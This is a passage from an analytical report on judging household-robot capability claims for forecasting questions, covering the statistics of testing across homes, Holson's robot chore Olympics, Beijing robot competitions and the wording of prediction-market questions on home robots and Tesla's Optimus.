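All the claims above about what was missing from the training data come from the companies that own the data. An outsider can't search Physical Intelligence's recordings for a particular kitchen, and even an honest company may not know everything in them. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is "practically difficult" to determine which tasks are truly seen or unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

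They add that this may not matter much in practice, since a robot that recombines old skills is as useful as one that does something truly new. That is right for the owner of an air fryer but only half right for a forecaster, because the next appliance may not closely resemble anything in the data. Their experiment suggests that variety in the data matters a lot. When they removed the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks, the model did much worse on short unseen tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

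A company may also collect data at the test site. Black and colleagues did so openly for their control, so Physical Intelligence had recordings from the rooms in which it tested the other versions. Nothing suggests that the main model was trained on those recordings, but readers have to rely on the paper for that. Ai and colleagues took the useful precaution of keeping the robot's recordings from generalization tests out of the training data. Otherwise, each round of testing would make the test rooms a little less new to the next model. Even with this precaution, engineers who have watched robots fail in the same mock kitchen for a year may choose the model that happens to suit that kitchen.

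A tester without access to the training data can still partly check whether a robot does more than repeat its training, by making a good guess about what it was trained to do and asking for something different. Ai and colleagues had always trained their robot to put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub, so they asked it to do the reverse. A robot that mostly repeats its training will still put the dishes in the tub. Earlier models did poorly on this test, and π0.7 did much better. A tester with a dishwasher could ask the robot to put cups on the lower rack, since they usually go on the upper one.

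A better check is for the company to freeze its policy before anyone picks the test homes. If it also publishes a digital fingerprint of the policy file by then, any later training on those homes will change the fingerprint. A dishwasher that went on sale after the fingerprint was published can't be in the training data, although a nearly identical older model might be.

### Counting homes as well as trials

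Repeated trials in one home are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in other homes, because a cabinet door that is too stiff for the robot on the first trial will still be too stiff on the tenth.

A simple formula gives the loss of information. Suppose a tester visits k homes and runs m trials in each, and the outcomes of any two trials in the same home have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the home makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given home. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured success rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each trial shares its luck with the m − 1 others in that home. The effective number of independent trials is therefore

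km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a robot is tested five times in each of 20 homes, and the correlation between trials in the same home is ρ = 0.3, the 100 trials give about as much information as 100/2.2, or about 45, independent trials. For a measured success rate of 80%, this increases the 95% margin of error from about 8 percentage points either way to about 12.

A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. If a robot succeeds in 80% of trials overall, its chance of success in a given home is 86% after one success there and 56% after one failure. The table shows how much information 100 trials provide at different values of ρ.

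| How the 100 trials are spread | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 home, 100 trials | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 homes, 20 trials each | 34 | 15 | 8 |
| 20 homes, 5 trials each | 71 | 45 | 29 |
| 50 homes, 2 trials each | 91 | 77 | 63 |
| 100 homes, 1 trial each | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Running more trials in the same homes soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.3, trials in 20 homes are worth at most about 67 independent trials, however many are run. By the same calculation, the 30 trials per task in π0.5's three homes are worth about eight, and 50 items folded in one home are worth about three. These figures apply only to estimates of how the robot does in homes in general, and all 50 items count towards an estimate of how it does in that one home.

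The true value of ρ for household robots could be higher or lower than 0.3. A company could estimate ρ from its own results if it ran at least two trials in some of the homes, and outsiders could too if the company published the results for each home, not only the overall rate.

A simpler approach is to count each home as a pass or a fail and apply the usual 95% confidence bound for a run without failures. Three passes out of three support only the claim that the robot works in at least 37% of homes. A claim of 90% requires passes in 29 out of 29 homes, rather than 29 successful trials.

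This arithmetic assumes a random sample of homes from the population in question. If the homes belong to employees or enthusiastic volunteers, or are all large and recently built, adding more of them produces a precise estimate for the wrong population. Figure's 30 homes were all in the San Francisco area, and a flat in Naples or Osaka may have a kitchen too small for its robot to turn around in. Similarly, testing a robot on 50 mugs from one shop mostly shows how it handles that shop's mugs.

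### What a question has to fix

A forecasting question about unseen homes should first state which kinds of novelty it requires. For loading a dishwasher, it could reasonably require a new home and the household's own dishes, with the dishes where the household left them and the rack as full as they left it. Also requiring a task the robot wasn't trained on would make little sense, because every serious company will have trained its robots on dishwashers by 2028.

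The company shouldn't choose the homes or the objects. Someone independent could draw them from a list after the policy is frozen. The company may have good reasons to exclude some homes, such as those with stairs, but it should declare its exclusions before the draw, and the result should include the number of homes excluded. If the exclusions remove nine homes in ten, the question is about a different population from the one most readers will have in mind.

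The criterion needs a minimum number of homes as well as a minimum number of trials. "At least 100 trials in unseen homes" permits 50 trials in each of two homes, which would give only as much information as about six independent trials if the correlation between outcomes in the same home is ρ = 0.3. Requiring "at least 50 homes, with two counted trials in each" prevents this.

Rules about preparation are harder to settle, because some preparation is normal. Epoch AI's definition of tidying a bedroom lets a person show or tell the robot where things belong. A strict question could allow this and let the robot map the rooms, but forbid training on data from the home or moving furniture. A question about products might allow any preparation a customer would tolerate. According to Digital Trends, the maker of the Flourish 1 promises that the robot can learn a chore in about half an hour. A rule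 against all learning in the home would disqualify it even if it then worked every evening for a year. A question that allows teaching should limit the teaching time, forbid further teaching once the counted trials begin, and use different dishes in the trials than in the lesson.

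## Do public challenges and outside tests give better evidence?

A company that films its robot folding towels has usually picked towels because the robot folds them well. An outsider can remove that advantage by publishing a list of tasks and seeing who can do them. The roboticist Benjie Holson did this for household chores in September 2025. He wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that the World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot sports event in Beijing the month before, had disappointed him because chores are what people really care about.

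He set a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, tool use, fingertip work and wet jobs), 15 tasks in all, and filmed himself doing them. He chose tasks that would test the weak points of robots that learn from teleoperation. He thought operators couldn't feel forces or touch through the robot, could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing the hand, and worked to a precision of perhaps one to three centimeters. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, but he didn't expect one to use a key.

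To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously, taking at most ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to do a task won, but Holson would also accept later challengers that were at least 25% faster. He specified conditions that a film crew might otherwise relax. The paper towels for cleaning the window must start on the roll, the window must end up without ugly streaks, and the peanut butter jar must start and end closed. He ruled out a robot he had earlier programmed to get through a self-closing pull door, because it took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

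### Eleven tasks shown, ten completed

IHMC Robotics claimed the bronze medal for doors in October 2025, with a time of 18 seconds. On December 22, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented videos of 11 tasks. Scientific American credits the company with completing all 11, but the company counts only 10, because its robot could not peel an orange with its gripper and used a metal tool, which Holson's rules forbid. Scientific American also reports that another company, Sunday Robotics, completed the sock-rolling task.

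| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tool use | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
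| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: only with a tool, so unclaimed |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

The table shows the status of the prizes when Holson published a second set of tasks. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. It had already done the gold-medal door task, in which the robot has to pull the door and hold it open, so the easier silver-medal version probably stayed unclaimed because nobody bothered with it. An unclaimed prize therefore doesn't prove that robots can't do the task.

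Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. It says that the policies are "often not consistent" and that it didn't do everything it could to raise the rates. Most tasks used less than nine hours of training data, and the sock task used about eight.

The company also tested a model on the tasks that had learned from text and images but not from large amounts of robot data. This model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. The company ran the comparison itself, but the gap is very large. It suggests that the nine hours of recordings were not enough on their own, and that the main model also relied on what it had already learned from other tasks.

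This makes the entry good evidence of how quickly a company can teach a robot a new, narrow chore. An outsider picked the tasks, partly because he thought current methods would fail at them, and the company needed less than four months and very little data for each. In the robotics newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admits he was wrong to expect that some of the tasks would require force sensing and others hands with many fingers, since the robot managed with cameras and pincers.

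### How a robot that fails half the time wins gold

Holson's rules require one success on video. A robot with a 52% success rate has a 97% chance of producing that video within five takes. If all ten completed tasks had this success rate, a robot given one trial at each would complete all ten in about one of every 700 attempts at the full set. A team that could repeat each task until it worked would need about 19 trials in total, on average.

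The average may also hide large differences between tasks. Five tasks at 95% and five at 9% would average 52% too, and the videos could look the same.

The rules did not require robots to handle unfamiliar objects or settings. An entrant could train a robot on one sock and one lock, then film it using the same ones. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and Epoch AI found no evidence that the robot could use a key on other locks or doors. Holson could have tested this cheaply by mailing each entrant a sock.

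The rules for autonomy depended on trust. Holson visited Physical Intelligence, where he learned that its robots have no force sensing, but a visit isn't the same as supervising the counted trials. The rules also didn't require teams to say how many attempts they had made, and teams that failed had no reason to report it.

Holson reserved the right to be arbitrary, and he did need some discretion to judge the entries. His task for using a key begins with a keyring dropping into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson's second post lists a one-handed version as still unclaimed, in which the key drops into one hand and the robot unlocks the door without using the other. The original rules prohibited putting the keys down but didn't mention the other hand. That is reasonable for a friendly contest with homemade medals, but it would cause trouble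 for a forecasting question about whether a robot would "win the gold medal for using a key". One reader could say that it happened in December 2025, and another that it hadn't happened.

Holson may also have relaxed his time limit. Epoch AI estimates that robots take about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt, which is double his limit, yet he doesn't list that task as unclaimed. Alternatively, Holson may have folded the shirt more slowly than Epoch AI assumed a person would.

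Later claims are harder to check. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (April 10, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had beaten Physical Intelligence on the orange, key and sock tasks. Its robot supposedly peeled the orange by hand and unlocked the door 25% faster, which is exactly the margin Holson requires of a challenger. Holson's second post still lists the orange as unclaimed, but he probably wrote it before the announcement. Until he confirms the result, it is about as reliable as the company's other claims.

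### From fifteen years to six

Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He had assumed it would take much longer for a robot to do something useful in a human space, even in a demo. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half, but robots completed nearly all of them within three months.

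Both of Holson's numbers are minimums, so "at least six years" doesn't imply an even chance of home robots by 2032. The change between them also comes from the early part of the process. Holson names reliability and safety as the main remaining obstacles, and the Olympics measured neither. Not all of his original forecasts were too slow. He put the dress shirt at 3 to 10 years, partly because a strong hand small enough for a sleeve is hard to build, and Physical Intelligence couldn't do the task because its gripper didn't fit in the sleeve.

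The second set has 15 harder tasks. They include catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail flush, putting on a duvet cover, turning to page 67 of a paperback the robot is holding, and getting into a car and buckling up. Some of the tasks rule out shortcuts that the first set allowed. For example, a robot can't catch a thrown egg by taking ten times as long as a human. Several readers had complained that robots in the cleaning tasks waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so the new ketchup task requires the robot to leave no residue on the counter.

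The second set has a weaker rule on video speed. Holson still requires a video without cuts, but he stopped requiring normal speed after concluding, half in jest, that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply. A robot may still take up to ten times as long as he did, which allows 46 minutes for the duvet cover. But if the video is sped up by an unknown factor, nobody can check that limit without a clock in the frame.

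The new tasks still don't require repeated trials. It would be sensible to require a high success rate next for most of them, but people sometimes fail too. Holson says he can slide a fried egg onto a plate without breaking it only two times out of three, so a question that required a robot to succeed 95% of the time would set a much higher standard than he meets himself.

### Blind comparisons across laboratories

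*RoboArena*, a 2025 paper by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, tests robot policies on tasks that nobody knows in advance, which stops teams from training on the test. Evaluators at seven academic institutions use the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator makes up a task, sets the scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. *RoboArena* ranks seven policies using more than 600 of these comparisons.

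Developers can't prepare a policy for a particular drawer in a particular laboratory if an evaluator chooses it that morning. They also can't discard bad runs, because they don't hold the records. Evaluators don't know whose policy they are running, so they can't favor one developer's, even unconsciously.

But a ranking from pairwise comparisons doesn't say how good the winner is. A standard way to compute one, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each policy a score s and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B at

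1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score would not change them. The top-ranked policy could therefore succeed in 90% of trials, or it could fail in most of them while the others fail more often. A forecaster can use such a ranking to answer "Will model X overtake model Y?" but also needs success rates to answer "Will a robot load a dishwasher dependably?"

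RoboArena also tests policies on a single arm at a table. It could include a humanoid that walks around a kitchen only if the maker lent out robots or let outsiders run them, and makers have little reason to do that while a good video brings in customers.

### Remote control in Beijing

A different strength of large public competitions is that judges watch the robots perform. More than 100 teams entered robots in a half-marathon in Beijing on April 19, 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) reports that a judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalties, while chips and pressure-sensitive mats measured the times.

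The organizers of the 2026 Beijing Yizhuang humanoid robot half-marathon allowed remote control but penalized it. Autonomous and remote-controlled robots ran the same course and shared one ranking, but the organizers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. At the planning stage, they also intended to add penalty time for both groups, according to Sun in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*. Operators had to stay in their vehicles unless leaving was absolutely necessary, and staff could no longer follow the robots on foot. A photograph in Yang (2025), *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, shows engineers running alongside the robot Tiangong Ultra as it crossed the finish line at the first race, in 2025.

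The winner was Flash, a robot from the phone maker Honor. It ran autonomously and finished in 50:26, compared with the human record of 57:20. A remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to rank above Flash. One that took 45 minutes would have run faster than Flash but lost, with an official time of 54 minutes. "Will the fastest robot be autonomous?" and "Will the winner be autonomous?" can therefore have different answers. The name "Flash" doesn't show that a robot ran autonomously either, because Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) includes a photograph of another Flash, from another team, finishing in the remote-controlled category.

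Li reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the rules allowed people to intervene in four specified situations, even in the autonomous category. Li also wrote that nearly 40% of the robots had achieved autonomous navigation. That seems to be a count of entries, since Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) had put autonomous teams at 38% of the field in March, before the race. The number of those robots that finished without help would be more useful to a forecaster.

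The organizers had also promised each team help with mapping the course. This is fair, since human runners can study a course too, but it means the race tested balance, endurance and navigation along a known route. A report in Scientific American contrasts running a premapped course with moving safely among people, a problem the humanoid maker Agility Robotics has spent much of the past two years working on. Neither ability involves handling objects such as plates.

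The rules of the World Humanoid Robot Games, the event that had disappointed Holson, changed between the first and second editions. In 2025, teams could use remote control in everything except freestyle gymnastics and dance, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Official Registration Now Open for 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games*. A repost of the rules in PassionateGeekz's *The 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games announces competition rules, opening in Beijing* defines a fully autonomous robot as one that does everything itself after the start command, which includes a robot replaying a stored dance.

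Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) announced 51 events and 666 teams for August 2026. Thirty events were competitive, such as races and football, and all of these except the hurdles had to be fully autonomous. The other 21 were "scenario-based" events modeled on work, including housekeeping and hotel service. In April, the organizers had written only that the rules for these would "encourage" autonomy. According to the broadcaster SBS, the practical tasks test whether robots can recover from errors without human intervention. The organizers may have tightened the rules by August, or SBS may have described the aim and not the requirement. Under the published rules, autonomy was optional in the housekeeping events, so success in them would not by itself show that a robot can do housework autonomously.

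Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, reports that two robots at the Games beat Usain Bolt's 100-meter record, the faster in 9.39 seconds. According to the summary of Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026), the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, warned in Scientific American that people who see a machine do one thing well tend to assume that it has a person's general competence. The Games had an advantage over a company's video because spectators could watch the hammering as well as the sprint.

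Some rulebooks are stricter about operators. Tsinghua University's *RCC2026 Rules Manual*, for a contest between fixed robot arms, bans internet or remote human control while a robot is being scored but allows on-site computers. A judge can check for a network connection much more easily than for a remote operator in another building.

### Counting the losers

A contest can have the same selection problem as a video chosen from many takes. If 100 teams each enter a robot with a 10% chance of completing a chore, and each robot gets one trial, a reader who sees only a winner learns little more than if one company had filmed 100 takes and released the best.

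The full results are much more informative, because they would show about ten successes and 90 failures. This is the main advantage of the Beijing format over Holson's, if the organizers publish every result and not only the medals. Holson's page lists the winners but doesn't show how many teams tried to wash the pan.

A contest's full results give more information about the robots as a group than about any one of them. If 12 of 20 robots clear a table, the group's success rate is 60%, but each robot has had only one trial. One success in one trial supports a claim of only 5% reliability, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. To learn more about the winner, the organizers would have to test it on the same task many times, which takes time and is dull to watch.

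The number of teams can also overstate how many different systems took part. As far as Holson could tell, all the kickboxers at the 2025 Games were the same small Unitree humanoid running the same code. The half-marathon attracted more than 300 robots from 26 brands, which means many of them shared hardware and perhaps software.

Robot makers also run contests, such as a 2026 challenge by the Shanghai company AGIBOT that drew 526 teams from 27 countries and included real-world tests, according to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026). The results can be good evidence about the teams that entered, but they are weaker evidence about AGIBOT's own robots if the company chose tasks that suit them. Physical Intelligence did not have that advantage with Holson's list.

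## How do existing forecasting questions handle these conditions?

People who write forecasting questions have less freedom to settle doubtful cases than Holson had with his medals, because others stake money or a forecasting record on the words as written. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote two of the most demanding questions about household robots, both with a deadline of January 1, 2030. One is *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money. The other is *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* on Metaculus. Manifold also has a version of the cook question, which uses the same criteria and will resolve to the same answer as the Metaculus question.

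Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test"* sets an easier target. The robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* counts only sales of robots that can do chores.

Polymarket and Kalshi offer contracts on the release of Tesla's Optimus. Accrue's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?* reproduces Polymarket's rules, and Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* summarizes Kalshi's. ClearMarket's *Will Tesla release Optimus by June 30, 2026?* lists UMA's optimistic oracle, an outside system for settling contracts, as Polymarket's arbiter. The oddest of the group comes from a Manifold user, Hazu, in *Will we see autonomous humanoid farmer robots by the end of 2025?*

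| Question | Human help | Reliability | Novelty | Speed | Evidence | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Robot must work "autonomously" | At most 5% failures | "A variety" of homes | Up to 5 times human time | Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies | Author's discretion |
| Cook | No rule in the mirrored text | At most 1% failures | Three kitchens absent from training | Up to 1.3 times a professional's time | Public, credible demo | Metaculus administrators' discretion |
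| Coffee Test | Robot must navigate "autonomously" | One success | Unfamiliar home | 20 minutes | Public report, plus press or journal coverage | Not named |
| 100,000 humanoids | No human in the loop | No rule | No rule | No rule | Not named | Author, in practice |
| Optimus, Polymarket | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Mainly Tesla's statements | UMA's optimistic oracle |
| Optimus, Kalshi | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | Tesla | Kalshi |
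| Humanoid farmer | Initial instructions only | No rule | No rule | No rule | Not named | Not named |

### Five chores out of six

Barnett lists six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, indoor plants and pets. The robot must do "at least 5 of these complete chores". If each kind counts as one chore, a robot that tidied, did the laundry and loaded the dishwasher would still need to do two of the other three, such as cooking dinner and repotting a fern. That is a lot more than most companies are trying to show. But a trader could argue that vacuuming, mopping and dusting, which Barnett groups under cleaning, count as three chores.

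The navigation requirement could exclude a robot that does every chore. The robot must be able to get around "multi-level spaces", and if that means climbing stairs, a wheeled machine such as Weave's Isaac 1 would not qualify, even if it folds laundry well.

The reliability clause is the best part of the text. When someone gives the robot full instructions, it may fail at most 5% of the time. A failure is an error that would leave the chore below a minimum level of satisfaction unless a person fixed it. The robot's owner can apply this definition without the maker's logs, since owners know when they had to finish the job themselves.

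The clause covers errors, though, but not human help. An operator who guides the gripper onto a wet glass before the robot can drop it prevents an error, and the owner may never find out that anyone helped. The word "autonomously" should rule this out, but Barnett doesn't define it, so a resolver would have to decide whether a task still counts as autonomous after a single click from a remote assistant.

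The 5% failure limit is also an average across tasks. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at four chores and 80% of the time at cooking averages just over 95%, so it could pass despite its poor cooking. Barnett separately requires results at least as good as most people's, but sets no numerical threshold for this. A pan left slightly greasy might not count as a failure but still fall short of that standard.

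He also does not set a number of trials. Supporting a 95% success rate takes 59 trials without a failure, or 295 for five chores tested separately. A household that runs the dishwasher every evening does 59 loads in two months, so a reviewer who lived with the robot for that long could supply good evidence about dishes in one home, but a weekend would be too short. However, the criteria accept "independent reviews, testimonials, or high-quality case studies", so read literally, a few testimonials would be enough. Testimonials from happy owners show that people like the robot, but those owners may not know whether it fails 3% or 8% of the time.

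Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. By that estimate, the faster of today's robots could meet the time limit.

Barnett reserves discretion over everything else, possibly after consulting experts. The text doesn't specify how many homes count as a variety or how to measure user satisfaction, so he will have to decide both, and traders are partly forecasting his judgment.

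### The argument over Figure's video

Traders on Manifold argued in the comments about a promotional video for Figure 03, Figure's humanoid robot. One thought the robot now had almost all the required skills. Another thought the video looked incredible but demonstrated little, because the company could have arranged the tasks, trained the robot specifically for them, filmed several takes and changed the set-up until everything worked.

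They also disagreed about laundry. An optimist thought robots were very close to meeting that part of the criteria, since the video showed every step except ironing to some degree. A skeptic asked whether anyone would trust "that thing with an iron" and conceded only that Figure was making progress. The skeptic didn't think a polished, edited video established that the robot was close even on the steps it did show.

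The skeptics were right about reliability, but they went a little far in giving the video almost no weight. If a policy was controlling the robot, even a selected take shows what is possible.

Nobody in this exchange claimed that the market should resolve YES. The optimist agreed that the robot would not yet satisfy users as the criteria require. This is partly because Barnett's evidence clause doesn't let a maker's own video replace independent accounts from real homes. The traders therefore argued about how far the video should move their forecasts. If the question had been "Will a robot do the laundry by 2030?", they would have been arguing about whether it was already settled.

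Traders also argued about price. One suggested that the robot should count only if it costs no more than hiring people for five years. Others replied that nobody should change the criteria after people have bet, and that the text neither caps the price nor requires the robot to be on sale. Another trader objected that there can't be satisfied users unless people can at least lease the robot. The reply was that users only have to be people other than the developer.

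That answer fits the text better. A company could lend robots to 50 families, let an independent researcher report on them and meet the evidence clause without selling any. The market could also resolve YES on a robot no household could afford. One trader imagined a working robot that cost $1 million to run in a laboratory. That robot would fail the criteria because it was in a laboratory, not because of its cost.

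### Sixty dishes without a failure

The cook question is much stricter. The robot must cook at least twenty dishes in at least three kitchens that were not in its training, with a failure rate of at most 1%. A failure is anything that prevents it from making the intended dish in an edible and familiar form. The dishes must come from an ordinary cookbook, combine at least three ingredients and involve more preparation than putting food on a plate and microwaving it. The robot may take up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them.

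It isn't clear whether the twenty dishes are a total or a minimum for each kitchen. Either way, a robot that cooks only the minimum must do it perfectly, because a single failure would exceed the permitted rate. One failure in 20 dishes is a rate of 5%, and one in 60 is 1.7%.

A perfect run still falls short of the stated threshold. By the one-sided 95% bound for a run without failures, 20 dishes support a success rate of only 86.1%. Sixty support

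0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%, which leaves room for a robot that fails five times as often as the criteria permit. To support 99%, the robot would have to cook 299 dishes without a failure.

The next table gives the chance of a perfect run, assuming that each dish succeeds or fails independently.

| True success rate | 20 dishes in total | 20 dishes in each of three kitchens |
|---|---|---|
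| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

If twenty dishes are enough, a robot that succeeds on 95% of dishes has a better than one-in-three chance of passing. If the question requires sixty, a robot that fails on exactly 1% of dishes, and should therefore resolve the question YES, will spoil at least one dish in 45% of attempts. The criteria also don't limit the number of attempts. A team whose robot succeeds on 95% of dishes could repeat the 60-dish test 15 times in private and have about an even chance of recording at least one perfect set.

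Metaculus's administrators could instead apply the 1% to the robot's whole record and wait for several hundred dishes. That is probably the better reading of "failure rate", but it would make the minimum of twenty pointless, and the criteria don't require anyone to publish such a record.

Success in three kitchens is also weak evidence that a robot can work in the "arbitrary kitchen" of the headline. Even if the three were a random sample, success in all of them would support only the claim that the robot works in at least 37% of kitchens. The company may be free to choose both the kitchens and the dishes.

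The choice of dishes matters for speed as well. The limit is 130% of a professional cook's average time, which is far stricter than Barnett's limit for housework and well below Epoch AI's range for current robots. But a stew may take 20 minutes of work and 160 minutes of simmering. The robot may then take 234 minutes in all, and since the stew simmers no slower for a robot, that leaves 74 minutes for the work, or 3.7 times what the cook needs. For a ten-minute omelet, it gets 13 minutes. A company with a slow robot would do well to pick stews. (If nobody has data on a dish, the question falls back on the time in a cookbook or the judgment of professional cooks, which is more provision for missing data than most of these questions make.)

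The criteria that Manifold reproduces don't mention operators or interventions. A resolver could still reject a teleoperated robot cook because the headline question is about "an AI". Manifold also refers readers to further fine print on Metaculus.

### One cup of coffee

A question can avoid the sampling problem by requiring only one success. Part of Metaculus's question on the arrival of general AI, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, requires a system to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions. A single demo is enough to meet this requirement.

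In the Coffee Test market, too, a robot could fail in nineteen houses and still qualify by succeeding in the twentieth, as long as somebody documents the successful run, including the time taken, and the press or a scientific journal covers it. The numbered criteria require the robot to move around the house autonomously, but they don't clearly forbid an operator from controlling it while it makes the coffee. A resolver would probably reject such a run anyway, because the background text describes a test for autonomous robots.

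In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 73% chance that a robot would pass the Coffee Test before 2029. In December 2025 they had given Barnett's household robot a 49% chance, with a deadline one year later, and in September 2025 they had given the cook 24%. The coffee and cook markets are tiny and the three figures are months apart, so only their order is worth much attention. Traders gave the household robot about twice the cook's probability, even though a general household robot sounds harder to build. This is probably because Barnett allows it five times the failure rate and nearly four times as much time, relative to people.

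The traders didn't always keep to the criteria. One comment on the coffee market took the launch of a home robot as a sign that a robot would pass in 2026. A follow-up cast doubt on this because the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes. Neither the launch nor the data collection shows whether the robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### On sale, with or without an operator

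The market on the first company to sell 100,000 humanoids sets requirements for what the robot can do as well as how many are sold. Private households must be able to buy the robot at an advertised price, and it must do at least five of 15 tasks "out of the box", including brewing tea, walking a dog and changing a toddler's diaper. It must also work independently, with no human in the loop, and the criteria explicitly exclude remote control.

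When 1X opened preorders for NEO in October 2025, a comment on Manifold linked to the order page. On October 29, the market's author ruled that NEO didn't qualify because it was mostly remote controlled, according to an AI-written summary of the author's comment. The clause was easy to apply because 1X openly offered remote experts, but it would be much harder to apply if a company hid its operators.

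The word "mostly" could make a later resolution ambiguous, because the rule forbids any human in the loop, while the ruling refers to how much remote control NEO needs. If NEO learns to do five of the listed tasks alone and 1X still offers an expert for the rest, NEO qualifies only if the rule applies to each task rather than to the whole robot. Traders evidently thought 1X could still win, because it remained the favorite after the ruling, at 21%.

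The market sets no success rate, so a robot that brews tea in one trial out of three arguably "can" brew tea. It also isn't clear whether the count includes robots sold before they could do the chores. Since the author allows features to arrive later as downloads, 1X might ship 100,000 NEOs that depend on operators and then release an update that lets them do five tasks alone. Traders could then disagree about whether to count those 100,000 sales or only sales made after the update.

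Polymarket's Optimus contract doesn't require the robot to have any particular ability. It pays out if Tesla opens a live checkout or takes paid preorders from the general public, in any region, for a bipedal humanoid intended for consumers. A fully teleoperated robot would count, and paid preorders would count even if Tesla hadn't built the robot yet.

Polymarket's rule is precise about sales. In the autumn of 2026, Modar Alaoui, who runs the Humanoids Summit, claimed that Tesla might open an Optimus waitlist around the event on December 1 and 2. On November 1, Elon Musk answered "No" when asked whether consumers could order the robot in December. Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot* points out that this still left room for a waitlist without a binding order. Polymarket's traders already knew that a free waitlist would not affect the outcome, but that the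 question would resolve YES if Tesla took deposits from the public.

News reports can describe these conditions less precisely than the contracts do. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla Has 'Massive Advantage' Before Selling Optimus in the Market* (August 24, 2026) put Polymarket's odds of an Optimus release by December 31 at 9% and described the contract as a bet on a commercial launch. According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket's markets, that contract has the same wording as the earlier one for June. Tesla could therefore make it resolve YES by opening a deposit page, a year or more before delivering a robot.

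Kalshi's rule is shorter and harder to apply, at least in Solflare's summary. For a YES, Optimus "(or another humanoid robot)" must be on sale to the public before December 31, 2026. Read literally, the rule covers any company's humanoid, and DeGeurin reports that LG and Weave already have theirs on sale. However, the title and the instruction to verify the outcome from Tesla suggest that Kalshi means another Tesla humanoid. The summary also doesn't specify whether a deposit counts, and its rule excludes December 31, while the label "Before 2027" includes it. Kalshi's full contract terms may resolve these ambiguities. According to the summary, Kalshi also bars Tesla's employees and anyone with inside information from trading, a sensible precaution when one company controls the outcome.

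A question can cover both sale and ability. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) concerns a robot that the public can buy and that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and unassisted. "Reliably" still needs a numerical threshold, and few parents would accept a 95% success rate.

### A video as the standard

Hazu linked to a short YouTube video of a humanoid planting rice instead of describing the task. For the market to resolve YES, a robot's capabilities had to match those in the video. If the video was genuine, the robot in it already met this standard, so the answer could have been YES when the market opened. A video is also a poor standard because the resolver has to guess which features matter, such as the pace, the depth of the mud or the absence of a visible operator, and because the uploader could delete it.

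Hazu added that the robot must work for a full day, like a farm worker, with no help after its initial instructions. The text calls this level 5, after the highest level of driving automation. A robot could match a short video and still be far from able to work a full day, and the criteria don't specify which standard takes priority.

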